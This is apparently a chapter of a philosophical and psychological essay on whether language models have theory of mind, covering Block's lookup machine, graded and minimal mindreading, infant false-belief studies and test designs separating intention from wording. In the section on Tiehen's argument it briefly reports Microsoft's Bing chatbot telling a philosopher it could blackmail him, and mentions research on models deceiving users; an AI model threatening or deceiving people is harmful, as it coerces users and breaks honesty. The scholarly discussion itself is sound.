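Prediction alone may set the standard too low, since one can also predict a thermostat by saying that it wants the room to be warm. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a stricter "unity condition", under which talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only if it brings together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. A thermostat fails this condition because one simple physical description covers everything it does. Similarly, we should credit a model with theory of mind only if doing so explains what its answers about labels, telephone calls and glass chests have in common better than separate rules would.

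### A machine that never fails

If failures don't always rule out a mind, a perfect record may not prove one either. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block used an imagined machine to argue this, against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone says.

A person can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Programmers go through them all and store in a machine those in which one party's replies are always sensible. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one and types its second sentence, B. When the person replies with C, the machine looks for those that begin with A, B and C. The machine can always reply sensibly, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

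Block compares the machine to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but only passes each one's moves on to the other. The wit in the machine's replies comes from the programmers who thought of them. Block therefore defends what he calls psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

The machine would also answer every altered story about Sam's bag correctly, since the programmers would have thought about each one. It would be perfectly robust without working out what anybody believes. So no degree of robustness is by definition sufficient for theory of mind.

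The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block quotes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that his opponents were defining intelligence, and a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

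Dennett suggested amending the definition of intelligence to the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block replied that making this change concedes his point, because intelligence would then depend partly on how the system produces its replies. He also thought the amendment might exclude people, who may only postpone the exponential growth for as long as they need to.

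In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), Drew McDermott questioned whether the machine is as unintelligent as it seems. If scientists had a working computer model of a mind, another program could convert it into a table of replies. Nobody would have thought of the replies in advance, and McDermott argues that the table would be an optimised version of the model, with whatever intelligence the model had. Block had said in a note that a table produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because lookup is such elementary processing. The two disagree about whether to judge the lookup alone or the whole table, and testing a system with altered stories cannot settle that disagreement.

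The size of the table matters more for real systems than Block's reply suggests. A network with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which is far too few to store his table. If it answers correctly across an enormous range of conversations that nobody wrote down, it must be using something more general than stored replies. Robustness can therefore be strong evidence of more general processing in a network of this size, even though it can't prove the same for every possible machine.

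However, the size argument only rules out storing answers one by one, not using a shortcut such as naming the old place, which takes almost no memory. Block mentions a hybrid of a few stored conversations and a bag of tricks, which might do as well as most people without being any cleverer than a pure lookup table. A shortcut needs a lot of memory only when the variations change the answer. If twenty yes-or-no facts about who saw, heard or read what all affect the answer, a table of every combination needs about a million entries, and with forty such facts it needs over a trillion. A compact rule that still gave the right answers would have to combine those facts much as a person does when keeping track of what each character knows.

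### The same answers or the same computation

Hu and colleagues think that much of the dispute about language models comes from two different standards. Behaviour-matching means giving the same answers as people, and computation-matching means reaching those answers by the same kind of process. They write the process as a function f, which takes an observed action A and gives the mental states M that explain it. A model has its own function, f′, and its own answers, M′. The claim that the model "has theory of mind" can then mean three things:

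1. The model gives the answers that people give (M′ = M).
2. It also uses the computation that people use, whatever that is (f′ = f).
3. It uses the same computation, and that computation is theory-like: a model of how mental states produce actions, which the system runs in reverse to get from actions to mental states.

Each claim includes the one before it. Hu and colleagues note that most positive findings support the first, while researchers who use adversarial tests are usually testing the second. A model could match people on the standard stories while using a different computation, in which case both groups would be right.

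They illustrate the difference with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror and shows self-recognition by touching the dot. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but we would not have to conclude that it recognised itself or that the test is useless for children. The same answer applies to the dilemma that Ullman drew from Kosinski's results.

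Altered stories matter most for the second sense. Two functions can agree on every standard story and differ on other inputs, so a researcher can tell them apart only by testing those other inputs. In the first sense, the alterations are just more questions for comparing answers, and someone who cares only about the standard stories can ignore them.

In both senses, people's answers are the standard, even when those answers are wrong. People often fail the stories with transparent containers, so a model that always got them right would match people less well. The robustness criterion instead requires correct answers. A critic who treats an error as proof that a model doesn't compute as people do needs evidence that people don't make the same error.

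It is also unclear why theory of mind should require the human computation. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds turn out to work quite differently from ours. He thinks calling them unintelligent would be crude chauvinism. His psychologism rules out at least one kind of processing without requiring any particular kind. By the same reasoning, a Martian who reliably worked out what people believe and want would have a theory of mind, though not in the second sense.

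Hu and colleagues favour the computational standard because nobody can test every social situation, and a list of matched answers will always leave most of them out. If we knew the computation, we would know what to expect in the rest. But for this it is enough to know that the model uses some general computation. It has to be the human one only if we want to use the model to learn about people, or to predict that it will fail where they do. Psychologists also still disagree about what f is, so nobody can yet check directly whether f′ equals it.

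A standard between the first two senses fits the question under debate better. It requires the system to answer correctly across a wide range of situations, by a process that takes account of what others have perceived and what they want. Altered stories are relevant to this standard because they test whether the answers depend on those perceptions and desires.

### Arguments that debunk machine minds

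Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine two general ways of arguing that language models have no mental states. They call the first the robustness strategy. It works much like Ullman's multiplication argument. For a model and some capacity C, it has three steps:

1. If the model has C, it should perform robustly on any type of task for which having C is enough.
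2. It fails a task of that type.
3. So we should be less confident that it has C, because C is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

This is the evidential version of the robustness criterion, since its conclusion is only that we should be less confident. The first step also requires less than it seems to. Theory of mind is rarely enough for a task on its own. For example, understanding a story about Sam also requires knowing about labels and bags.

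Grzankowski and colleagues raise four difficulties. The first is that a model may have the capacity but fail for some other reason. Models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as single letters. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that this is more like a problem with eyesight than with thinking.

The second is that people make similar mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although it was Noah's ark. Language models have made a comparable mistake with an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to operate on his son says, "That boy is my son!" The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models gave the same answer to a version in which the mother had died in the crash. This closely resembles saying that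 Sam expects chocolate when she can see popcorn.

The comparison with the Moses question shows that someone can give a rehearsed answer and still be able to reason. We know this about people because most of those who fall for the question can say who built the ark when asked directly. To conclude the same about a model, we need to see it succeed in some comparable way, as GPT-4 did in Pi and colleagues' experiment and GPT-3.5 did not.

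The third difficulty concerns memorised questions. A critic who says that a new story is only a minor variation on an old one should be able to say how much novelty would be enough. The fourth is what Grzankowski and colleagues call the specificity problem. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs, but a creature without this discomfort might still have beliefs. Similarly, we can't tell which errors count against a model until we decide which features of human mindreading belong to theory of mind and which merely accompany it.

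These difficulties show that a failure is not conclusive, which is consistent with the third step. They are reasons to treat many failures as weak evidence, but the strategy still holds where an experiment has ruled out other explanations for the failure.

The second strategy, the etiological one, relies on how a model came about or how it works. Some critics argue that mental states are superfluous because next-token prediction already explains the model's behaviour. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that the two explanations need not compete, just as neurons and beliefs both explain what people do. Predicting the next token after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, so training to predict text might teach a system arithmetic. Other critics argue that the model's history excludes mental states, for example because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues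 answer that these critics have shown neither that mental states require such a history nor that training leaves a model unable to represent what its readers think.

Grzankowski and colleagues add that next-token prediction explains any output equally well and so predicts none in particular. It is compatible with both shallow pattern matching and a general theory of mind, and only these more specific hypotheses lead to different predictions about altered stories. Robustness tests can therefore help distinguish between the two, which facts about training cannot do. Grzankowski and colleagues nevertheless present both the appeal to robustness and the appeal to training as unsuccessful attempts to debunk machine minds.

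Grzankowski and colleagues call their own view "modest inflationism". People often say that chatbots know, believe and want things, and they treat this as some evidence about what those words mean, though better evidence can overturn it. They accept attributions of mental states that can be understood in undemanding terms, but are much more cautious about consciousness. For instance, one can follow Jerry Fodor in defining a belief as an internal state that has a certain content and plays the usual causal role of a belief. A model with such a state has a lean kind of belief, even if human belief involves more. They call the minimum requirements for having a mental state "lower bounds".

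One might object that this is trivial, since a model that meets a definition of belief obviously has belief as so defined. Defenders of the lean definition reply that it picks out a real mental kind and not an arbitrary set of conditions. That is plausible, but the condition still isn't easy to meet. The definition doesn't require consciousness, but it does require the causal role. To represent what Sam believes, even in this lean sense, a model needs a state that changes with what she sees and hears and that guides its predictions about her. Altered stories test whether it has one. Users' willingness to attribute beliefs to a model adds little evidence, because people also confided in ELIZA, a 1960s program that answered by picking out key words. Its creator's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

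### Tiehen's causal argument

Justin Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, reaches the opposite conclusion without relying on errors in altered stories. He argues from what models can learn:

1. No system can learn causal relations from purely statistical data unless it starts with some causal assumptions.
2. Standard language models learn from purely statistical data and start with no causal assumptions.
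3. So they don't understand causal relations.
4. Theory of mind is a theory of what mental states cause and what causes them, and a system that doesn't understand causation cannot grasp it.
5. So standard language models have no theory of mind.

The first premise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates it with church records from Murcia, Spain, from 1600 to 1836. Rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think drought explains the correlation, because it led people to pray and also tended to come before rain. If they are right, then in Pearl's notation P(rain | prayer) is greater than P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) is not, where "do" means that someone intervenes to make the prayer happen. The correlation alone cannot show whether this explanation is right or prayer caused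 the rain.

This premise is sound for a table that records only prayer and rain. The second premise is more doubtful, because the text that models learn from also contains reports of experiments, accounts of what happened when somebody intervened, and plain statements such as "drought caused both". People learn much of what they know about causes from such text. Tiehen could answer that a system with no prior grasp of "cause" would not understand it, but Pearl's point about correlations doesn't establish that claim about meaning. Developers also train many current models by letting them act and rewarding the results, so these models learn partly from the effects of their own actions. Tiehen acknowledges that some researchers are more optimistic about causal reasoning in language models, and mostly sets out to show what follows if Pearl is right.

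The fourth premise uses Lewis's method of defining terms. Tiehen imagines a tiny theory on which bodily damage causes pain, pain causes anxiety and anxiety causes nail-biting. Someone who had never heard of pain or anxiety could learn what they are by being told that there are two states, x and y, such that damage causes x, x causes y and y causes nail-biting. But they would need to understand "causes" already.

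This assumes that people understand one another through a causal theory, which is the third and most demanding of Hu and colleagues' senses. Tiehen sets aside the main rival view, that people use their own minds to simulate others. He also needs to say what understanding causation involves. Four-year-olds who predict where Sally will look can't explain what a cause is, but defenders of the causal theory say the children grasp it tacitly. If a tacit grasp is enough for a child, a model might have one too, and only its behaviour or inner workings could show whether it does.

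Tiehen explains why models do well on many theory-of-mind tests by noting that words for mental states appear in text even though the states themselves are hidden. In the sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" is as easy to see as "crying", so a model can learn which words go together without inferring a hidden cause. This may explain much of their success, but the usual false-belief story doesn't include what the character believes. The model has to get the answer from who left the room and what happened meanwhile. The minority of models in Trott and colleagues' study that responded to whether the character had been present were therefore picking up more than associations between mental words.

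He also argues that a system with theory of mind would use it all the time. It would threaten, plead, lie and ask for help to get what it wanted, and he finds little evidence that models do this. One of his examples is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a philosopher in 2023 that it could blackmail him but did not follow up. He grants that research on models that seem to deceive their users could count against his argument.

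The argument conflates an ability with a motive. Someone who understands others well but wants nothing from them has no reason to threaten anyone. A chatbot that explains a joke to a puzzled user, or guesses what a vague request is for, may already be using whatever understanding of minds it has. Tests were supposed to show whether it does these things by modelling the user or by some shortcut.

### How much failure is too much

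Tiehen's conclusion doesn't depend on how many mistakes a model makes. If he is right, a standard language model that passed every altered story would still have no theory of mind. Block's argument also implies that a perfect record wouldn't prove a system has theory of mind, but it allows that a system could fail often and still have it. A paralysed person, or one who thinks it wise to play dumb, is intelligent despite failing to give intelligent replies. For Block, the wrong kind of processing disqualifies a system, and errors matter only as evidence of that processing.

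Computation-matching allows for, and even predicts, the errors that people make. An error that people rarely make, like GPT-4's error about announced moves, needs an explanation, such as the model receiving the text in an unusual way.

Lewis and Dennett both allow for some errors, but neither specifies an acceptable error rate. For Lewis, the attribution fails when the system loses a connection that is central to the role, or when a different role fits the system equally well. For Dennett, it fails when another description predicts the system's behavior much better for little extra effort. Modest inflationism can lower the standard further by attributing a less demanding state, but each reduction also makes the attribution less informative about how the system will behave.

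The reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues tested do fairly well on either view, since their worst errors were on kinds of story that people also fail. The results for OpenAI's o1 are more troubling because it did far worse on true beliefs than on false ones. People are usually right about where things are, so a system that so often treats a well-informed character as mistaken has trouble with the most common case the role covers.

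## Minimal and graded theory of mind

A system that mindreads imperfectly may still fail systematically. It might track something simpler than beliefs, which gives the right predictions in some situations but not others. Psychologists have worked out one such simpler form of mindreading in detail, partly to explain a puzzle about infants.

### Two systems for tracking beliefs

In 2005, Onishi and Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds seem to expect people to act on false beliefs. The infants saw a slice of watermelon go into a green box while an actor watched, and then move to a yellow box while she couldn't see. They looked longer when she reached into the yellow box than into the green one, as if they had expected her to go where she had last seen the melon. When she had seen it move, they looked longer when she reached into the green box. Yet most three-year-olds fail the standard test,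 in which they have to say where someone with a false belief will look.

Apperly and Butterfill (2009) suggested in *Do Humans Have Two Systems to Track Beliefs and Belief-like States?* that mindreading has to be both fast and flexible, and that these demands conflict. Someone playing a fast game has to anticipate an opponent at once, while a jury may need days to work out what a defendant knew. They proposed that infants and adults share a fast but inflexible system for tracking belief-like states, and that a slower, more flexible system develops alongside it in childhood.

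Apperly and Butterfill modelled their account on research on number. When 14-month-olds see two or three objects go into a box, they tend to search for each of them, but when they see four go in, they tend to search only once. Adults who are prevented from counting can also judge small sets exactly, but only up to three or four items. This shared limit suggests that adults still have the system that infants use. Apperly and Butterfill call limits that help identify a system "signature limits", and they expected the fast system for tracking beliefs to have some too.

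### Building a minimal theory of mind

Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, then described what the fast system could represent instead of beliefs. They compare it to avoiding poisonous food by smell. A person who has never heard of toxins can avoid many of them by refusing anything that smells foul, and the question is whether belief has something like an odour. Their construction adds four principles, one at a time:

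1. **Goals.** Bodily movements form units directed at outcomes. A goal is the outcome that the movements occur in order to bring about, so an observer can see a reach as being for the food without attributing an intention to anyone.
2. **Encountering.** Each agent has a field, which contains the objects that are near enough, well enough lit and not behind an opaque barrier. An agent encounters whatever is in her field, and cannot act on an object as her goal until she has encountered it.
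3. **Registration.** An agent registers an object at the place where she most recently encountered it. The registration is correct if the object is there, and her action will succeed only if it is correct.
4. **Registration as a cause.** When an agent's goal involves an object, she acts as if the object were where she registers it, even if it has moved.

The third principle predicts that a misinformed agent will fail, and the fourth also predicts where she will go. In one experiment, low-ranking chimpanzees went for food more often when a dominant rival had seen it hidden but not moved. The third principle is enough to explain this, because the chimpanzee only has to expect its rival to miss the food. The fourth is needed to predict which box the actor in Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment will reach for.

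The story of John's cat shows how far registration can go:

- John puts the cat in the basket, so he registers ⟨cat, basket⟩.
- Mark moves the cat to the box while John is at school. The cat is outside John's field, so his registration stays the same.
- John comes home, and his goal is to get the cat. He therefore acts as if it were in the basket.

This is the right answer, and it doesn't require representing John as thinking anything. Registration is a relation between a person, an object and a place, like the relation of sitting between two people. Registration also gives the right answer when John watches the move, because he then encounters the cat at the box and registers it there. So a system could pass both the false-belief story and this true-belief control without any concept of belief.

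### Where registration gives the wrong answer

Registration relates people to objects themselves, so it makes no difference how a person thinks of the object. Suppose Lois Lane registers Superman in the sky. Superman is Clark Kent, so she also registers Clark Kent in the sky, just as anyone standing to the left of Superman is standing to the left of Clark Kent. The same inference fails for belief, because Lois can believe that Superman is in the sky without believing that Clark is. An observer who tracked only her registrations couldn't understand why she goes on looking for Clark in the office. Failure to understand mistakes about identity should therefore be a signature limit of minimal theory of mind.

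Low and Watts (2013), in *Attributing False Beliefs About Object Identity Reveals a Signature Blind Spot*, tested this prediction on 16 three-year-olds, 16 four-year-olds and 20 adults. In one version of their identity test, participants first learned that a man behind a screen always reached for blue objects. They then saw a toy dog move from the left-hand box to the right-hand one, with its blue side facing the man and its red side facing them. The dog then turned round several times in a recess that only the participants could see, which showed them that it had two colours. It went back to the left-hand box with its red side facing the man.

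To the man, it looked as if a blue dog had gone into the right-hand box and a red one had come out. He had reason to think the blue one was still there, so he should reach to the right. There was in fact only one dog, and he had last encountered it on the left, so someone tracking his registrations would expect him to reach to the left.

The same people took a location test, in which a woman turned away to answer the telephone while a puppet moved a ball from one box to the other. In both tests, two windows lit up to signal that the person was about to reach, and the researchers recorded where participants looked during the next 1.75 seconds. The experimenter then paused the film and asked which box the person would look in. The table shows the percentage who got each test right.

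| Group | First look, location | First look, identity | Spoken answer, location | Spoken answer, identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year-olds | 94% | 6% | 31% | 13% |
| Four-year-olds | 100% | 6% | 75% | 56% |
| Adults | 90% | 25% | 100% | 95% |

In the identity test, 70% of the adults looked at the wrong box first and then gave the right answer. Low and Watts concluded that a fast system without a concept of belief guides people's eyes, while a flexible one guides what they say. They rejected the suggestion that the identity test just demands more self-control, since adults have plenty of it and still looked at the wrong box first.

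A more serious rival explanation is that participants needed more time. The identity story takes longer to work out, and participants heard the question only after the 1.75 seconds were over, so a single slow system might produce a wrong first look and a right answer a few seconds later. The case for a separate system would be stronger if adults had longer to think before the windows lit up and still looked the wrong way.

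### Full belief, or attention and memory

Some psychologists credit infants with a full concept of belief and blame three-year-olds' failures on the demands of answering a question. In *How fresh a look?*, Scott and Baillargeon describe one of their experiments, in which 18-month-olds seemed to understand a mistake about identity. The infants watched a woman with two toy penguins, one of which came apart. She repeatedly hid a key in that one and put it back together, which made the two look the same. While she was away, someone assembled the two-piece penguin and put it under a transparent cover, then put the other penguin under an opaque one. The woman came back with her key. Infants looked longer if she reached for the transparent cover, as if they expected her to mistake the penguin she could see for the one-piece toy.

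Butterfill and Apperly reply that the mistake concerns which type of penguin she is looking at. The infants could expect her to reason that she sees a one-piece penguin, that there is always one of each type, and that a two-piece penguin must therefore be under the other cover. For this reason Low and Watts used a single dog with two appearances. The reply protects the proposed limit, but it requires registration to cover an object's properties as well as its location. Butterfill and Apperly allow this, but every extension of this kind makes their theory harder to refute.

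In *False belief in infancy*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that both sides credit infants with too much, and that general processes of attention and memory can explain the results. Onishi and Baillargeon's infants had all seen the actor reach towards the green box three times before the test, so a reach towards the yellow box was new to them, and infants look longer at new things. Those who saw the melon move in the actor's presence had just watched something travel towards the yellow box, so her later reach in that direction was less novel. Those who saw it move in her absence watched the same movement, but her sudden return disrupted their memory of it. On this account, the infants' looking depended on what they remembered, not on what the actor believed.

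Scott and Baillargeon answer with a second version of the penguin experiment, in which the woman had no key. The events were visually almost the same, so novelty and forgetting should have had the same effect, but the infants looked about equally at both reaches. Without a key to hide, the woman had no reason to prefer either penguin. Heyes responds that without the key, infants may not have told the penguins apart. Scott and Baillargeon find this unlikely because one penguin was in pieces at the start of each of those trials.

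Heyes also recommends a better kind of test, like the goggles test she had earlier proposed for animals. Senju and colleagues had tried something similar in 2011. Infants of 18 months first played with a blindfold that was either opaque or secretly see-through. They then watched a woman wear a similar-looking blindfold while a puppet took a toy out of a box and carried it away. Infants who had played with the opaque blindfold looked towards the box where the toy had been, as if they expected her to reach there. The others showed no preference. Heyes calls the experiment very promising, but points out that the see-through blindfold may have been less distracting, making the infants who had played with it more likely to notice the toy leaving.

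### How the infant findings have fared

All of these explanations assume that the effect is reliable. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) tested 66 two-year-olds with four kinds of nonverbal measure and could not reproduce the earlier results for anticipatory looking or for tasks in which the child interacts with someone. In two preregistered studies, Kulke, Wuebker and Rakoczy (2019) made the films for anticipatory-looking tests increasingly realistic, but still could not reproduce the earlier results. Low and Watts also measured anticipatory looking, with only 16 children in each age group, so even the success rate of over 90% that they found on the location test needs confirmation.

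The largest study so far, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025), combined data from many laboratories on 521 toddlers and 703 adults. Participants watched an animated game of hide-and-seek in which the chaser either knew or didn't know where the other character was hiding. The adults' eye movements differed clearly between the two cases. Those of the toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not differ in the predicted way. According to *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025), the toddlers tended to look towards the true hiding place in both cases, and more so when the chaser was ignorant.

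The large study didn't test false beliefs, so it doesn't directly contradict Onishi and Baillargeon. But telling knowledge from ignorance should be easier than working out what someone falsely believes. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) note that children could pass some of the infant tests by tracking only whether someone knows something or not. The toddlers in the large study did not reliably show even this ability.

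The toddlers may have been capable of more than they showed. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (2022) points out that people seldom have reason to care what a stranger believes about an object, but they need to know what someone believed to tell cruelty from an honest mistake. For example, throwing away a bag with somebody's lunch in it is cruel only if the person who did it knew the lunch was there.

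These failures weaken the two-systems theory as an account of infants, but not the argument that registration alone can solve the cat story, which would hold even if no infant tracked registrations. That argument is more useful for judging machines.

### Three ways of having less than a full theory of mind

Butterfill and Apperly consider one virtue of their construction to be that it makes sense of degrees of theory of mind. But one mindreader can fall short of another in several ways, and a single scale would hide the differences between them. Let r(k, s) be the probability that a system answers correctly about a mental state of kind k in situation s.

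- It may handle fewer kinds of mental state. For some k, r(k, s) is then no better than guessing in any situation.
- It may handle a kind of state in a narrower range of situations, so that r(k, s) is high for some s and low for others.
- It may be less reliable, so that r(k, s) is well below 1 even in situations it can handle.

Children's development involves the first kind of difference. Poulin-Dubois (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Childhood*, describes a gradual progression from understanding basic desires to understanding false beliefs. The chimpanzee Sarah may have understood purposes without understanding beliefs, in which case she could have answered every variation on the banana problem correctly and still been wrong about every false-belief story.

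Robustness tests measure only range and reliability. Altering a false-belief story changes s but not k, since the question is still about a belief. Repeating the story or changing the names gives a better estimate of r in much the same situation. No number of these alterations can show whether the system can attribute desires or intentions. A system that fails them all may still be good at judging what people want.

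An average score also doesn't distinguish how many kinds of situation a system can handle from how reliably it handles them. On a test split evenly between opaque and transparent containers, a system that gets a random half of the stories right scores 50%, and so does one that is always right about opaque containers and always wrong about transparent ones. GPT-4 was closer to the second, because it erred so consistently on transparent containers. A simpler capacity with a signature limit would be reliable within a narrow range, which raises the question of whether GPT-4 had such a capacity.

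### The uneven profile of language models

The same generation of models did well at tracking beliefs about other people's beliefs, which many people find hard. In *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, Van Dijk (2025) reports a 2023 comparison of eleven models with children aged seven to ten. In one story, Sam asks his new classmate Helen where to buy stamps, and she sends him to the wrong place. The reader must judge statements such as "Helen thought Sam did not believe that she knew" where the shop was. Models trained to follow instructions did better than those trained only to predict text, and the GPT models among them often outperformed the children.

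Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) went further in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, testing up to six levels of nesting. They count the reader's own mental state as the first level, so "I think you believe that she knows" is third-order. They wrote seven new stories and asked models and people to judge whether statements about them were true or false. They report in their summary that GPT-4 exceeded adults at the sixth order.

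| Order | GPT-4 | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Fourth | 73.2% | 82.1% |
| Fifth | 82.1% | 98.2% |
| Sixth | 92.9% | 82.1% |

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between GPT-4 and the adults overall or at the sixth order. The only significant difference was at the fifth order, where the adults did better. To score the adults, the researchers had each of 29,259 participants judge one statement, and counted a statement as correct if most people got it right. A majority is usually right more often than its average member, so a typical individual would probably score lower than the table suggests. However, each order had only 14 different statements, and random answers would score 50%.

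Minimal theory of mind predicts nearly the opposite of this profile. A system that used only registrations could not represent what Helen thought Sam believed, because registrations can't be nested. It would do well when the cat is in a transparent box or on top of an opaque one, because John sees the cat when he walks in and so encounters it again. It would fail when Mark telephones John about the move, because hearing about the cat doesn't count as encountering it. GPT-4 did well on nested beliefs, failed when the object was in view, and in Shapira and colleagues' tests was usually right when someone told the character about the move.

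The results fit better with another simple capacity: a model might keep track of what the text says each character did, heard or came to know, without working out what the character could see. Stories about nested beliefs often say who told what to whom, so they state much of the necessary information, whereas the reader of a story about a glass chest has to infer that John sees the cat. The later reasoning models' errors also fit this pattern.

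Researchers can easily invent such a capacity after seeing the errors. To show that it is real, they would have to specify its limit in advance and check whether the errors occur where that limit predicts.

| Change to a story the model gets wrong | If the model has this limit | If its errors are unsystematic |
|---|---|---|
| Reword it without stating anything new | Same error | The error comes and goes |
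| State what the character comes to know | The error disappears | No consistent change |
| Replace sight with hearing or smell, still unstated | Same error | No particular pattern |
| Add more characters and events, but state what each one knows | Correct answer | More errors as the story gets longer |

GPT-4's errors with transparent containers pass the first two of these tests, because in Pi and colleagues' experiment rewording the story made no difference and stating what the character recognised removed most of the errors. But GPT-4 handled announced moves in Shapira and colleagues' tests and not in Strachan and colleagues', which shouldn't happen if the model reliably uses what the text states. Its accuracy on nested beliefs also didn't fall steadily with depth, or collapse at a particular level the way infants' searching collapses at four objects. So GPT-4 probably had a systematic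 limit concerning what characters can see, and also made errors that this limit doesn't explain.

A written version of the two-coloured dog task would help distinguish the possible capacities. A model that tracked only registrations would predict that the man reaches left, where the dog is. One that tracked what the text reports would predict that he reaches right, provided the story said that he saw a blue dog go in and a red dog come out. If the story gave only the positions of the dog and the man, the second model should fail too, while people who worked out what he saw should still answer correctly.

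### Whether graded attribution is too cheap

A critic may object that if theory of mind comes in degrees, almost anything has a little of it, so attributing it is uninformative. Heyes shows how this could happen if implicit theory of mind were defined as any set of processes that brings an animal's behaviour into line with others' mental states. Every animal that responds to novelty in the way she describes would then qualify, as would Clever Hans, the horse whose tapping matched the number his questioner had in mind.

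Butterfill and Apperly separate theory of mind abilities from theory of mind cognition. An animal has a theory of mind ability if it benefits from exploiting facts about what others perceive or believe, even if it represents only their posture or eyes. Theory of mind cognition requires representing mental states or something that plays part of their role. Hans benefited from what his questioners knew, but as far as Pfungst could tell, he responded only to their movements.

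Whether minimal theory of mind counts as theory of mind depends on the definition. Some researchers require a mindreader to represent representations, and registrations are not representations, so minimal theory of mind does not meet their definition. Whiten's definition requires only an intervening variable with some of the roles of a mental state. Minimal theory of mind meets this definition, but only once all four principles are in place. Zawidzki (2013), in *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly*, regards the choice between a full theory of mind and mere generalisation about behaviour as a false dichotomy, and a graded account can describe what lies between them.

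A graded attribution is informative if it specifies which kinds of mental state are tracked, in which situations, and how reliably. The claim that an animal tracks goals and registrations predicts that it will succeed when an object moves unseen and fail when somebody mistakes one object for two, whereas the claim that it has some theory of mind is compatible with any result. An informative claim about GPT-4 would be that it usually worked out a character's belief when the text stated what the character had come to know, and usually failed when the character's knowledge depended on an unstated fact about what the character could see. GPT-4's failures with announced moves count against the first half of that claim.

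## Behavioural tests that separate intention from surface pattern

When a model gets an altered story wrong, we learn that it overlooked something, such as the transparency of a bag, but not what it relied on instead. A more informative test makes a character's intention and the familiar wording point to different answers. The researcher varies each one while keeping the other fixed, and measures which one the model's answers follow. Psychologists have long used this kind of design to measure how much people's moral judgements depend on what someone believed and how much on what happened.

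### Four stories about a cup of coffee

In an example from Young and Waytz (2013), Grace is touring a chemical factory and makes coffee for a co-worker. She adds powder from a container labelled "toxic". The powder is sugar, but Grace believes the label. Changing what Grace believes, what the powder is, or both gives three more stories.

The usual wording leaves room for a shortcut. In the four versions that *Preserved intention understanding during moral judgments in schizophrenia* lists, the word "poison" doesn't appear when Grace innocently adds sugar, and "sugar" doesn't appear when she knowingly adds poison. A program could tell those two stories apart by looking for one word. The following version prevents this:

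> A kitchen has a jar of sugar and a jar of poison, which makes anyone who drinks it ill. Grace takes one of the jars and stirs some powder into Tom's coffee. Grace thinks the powder is sugar, not poison. The powder is poison, not sugar. Tom drinks the coffee.

We get the other three stories by swapping "sugar" and "poison" in the third sentence, the fourth or both, so all four contain exactly the same words. The table shows how three idealised systems would rate, from 0 to 100, the likelihood that Grace meant to harm Tom.

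| Story | Grace thinks it is | It is | Reads intention | Follows the outcome | Responds only to which words appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral act | sugar | sugar | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Accidental harm | sugar | poison | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Attempted harm | poison | sugar | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Intended harm | poison | poison | 100 | 100 | 50 |

Real answers will be less tidy, but we can still calculate how much each factor contributes:

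belief effect = (attempted + intended) / 2 − (neutral + accidental) / 2

outcome effect = (accidental + intended) / 2 − (neutral + attempted) / 2

interaction = (intended − attempted) − (accidental − neutral)

A system that reads intention has a belief effect of 100 and an outcome effect of 0. For a system that follows the outcome, the values are reversed. The interaction measures whether the outcome matters more when Grace intends harm. The belief effect minus the outcome effect always equals the rating for attempted harm minus the rating for accidental harm, so comparing those two stories is enough to show which factor has more influence.

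Some shortcuts would still work. A program that follows the most recent statement about the powder would look as if it followed the outcome, so half the stories should give the fact before the belief. A program that finds the word after "Grace thinks the powder is" would get all four stories right. To catch it, one could add a cook who thinks the opposite, or replace the statement about Grace's belief with a label that she reads. The label version might be much harder for a model like GPT-4, which often failed to infer what a character knew.

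### What people's judgements follow

The coffee stories vary what Grace believes and leave readers to infer what she wants. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, varied belief and desire separately. In one of his stories, Jenny welds a piece of metal her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether she wants to burn his hand, whether she thinks the heat will reach it, and whether he is burned or happens to let go. Cushman wrote all eight combinations for each of eight settings. One group of 160 people rated how wrong the behaviour was, and another rated how much blame the person deserved.

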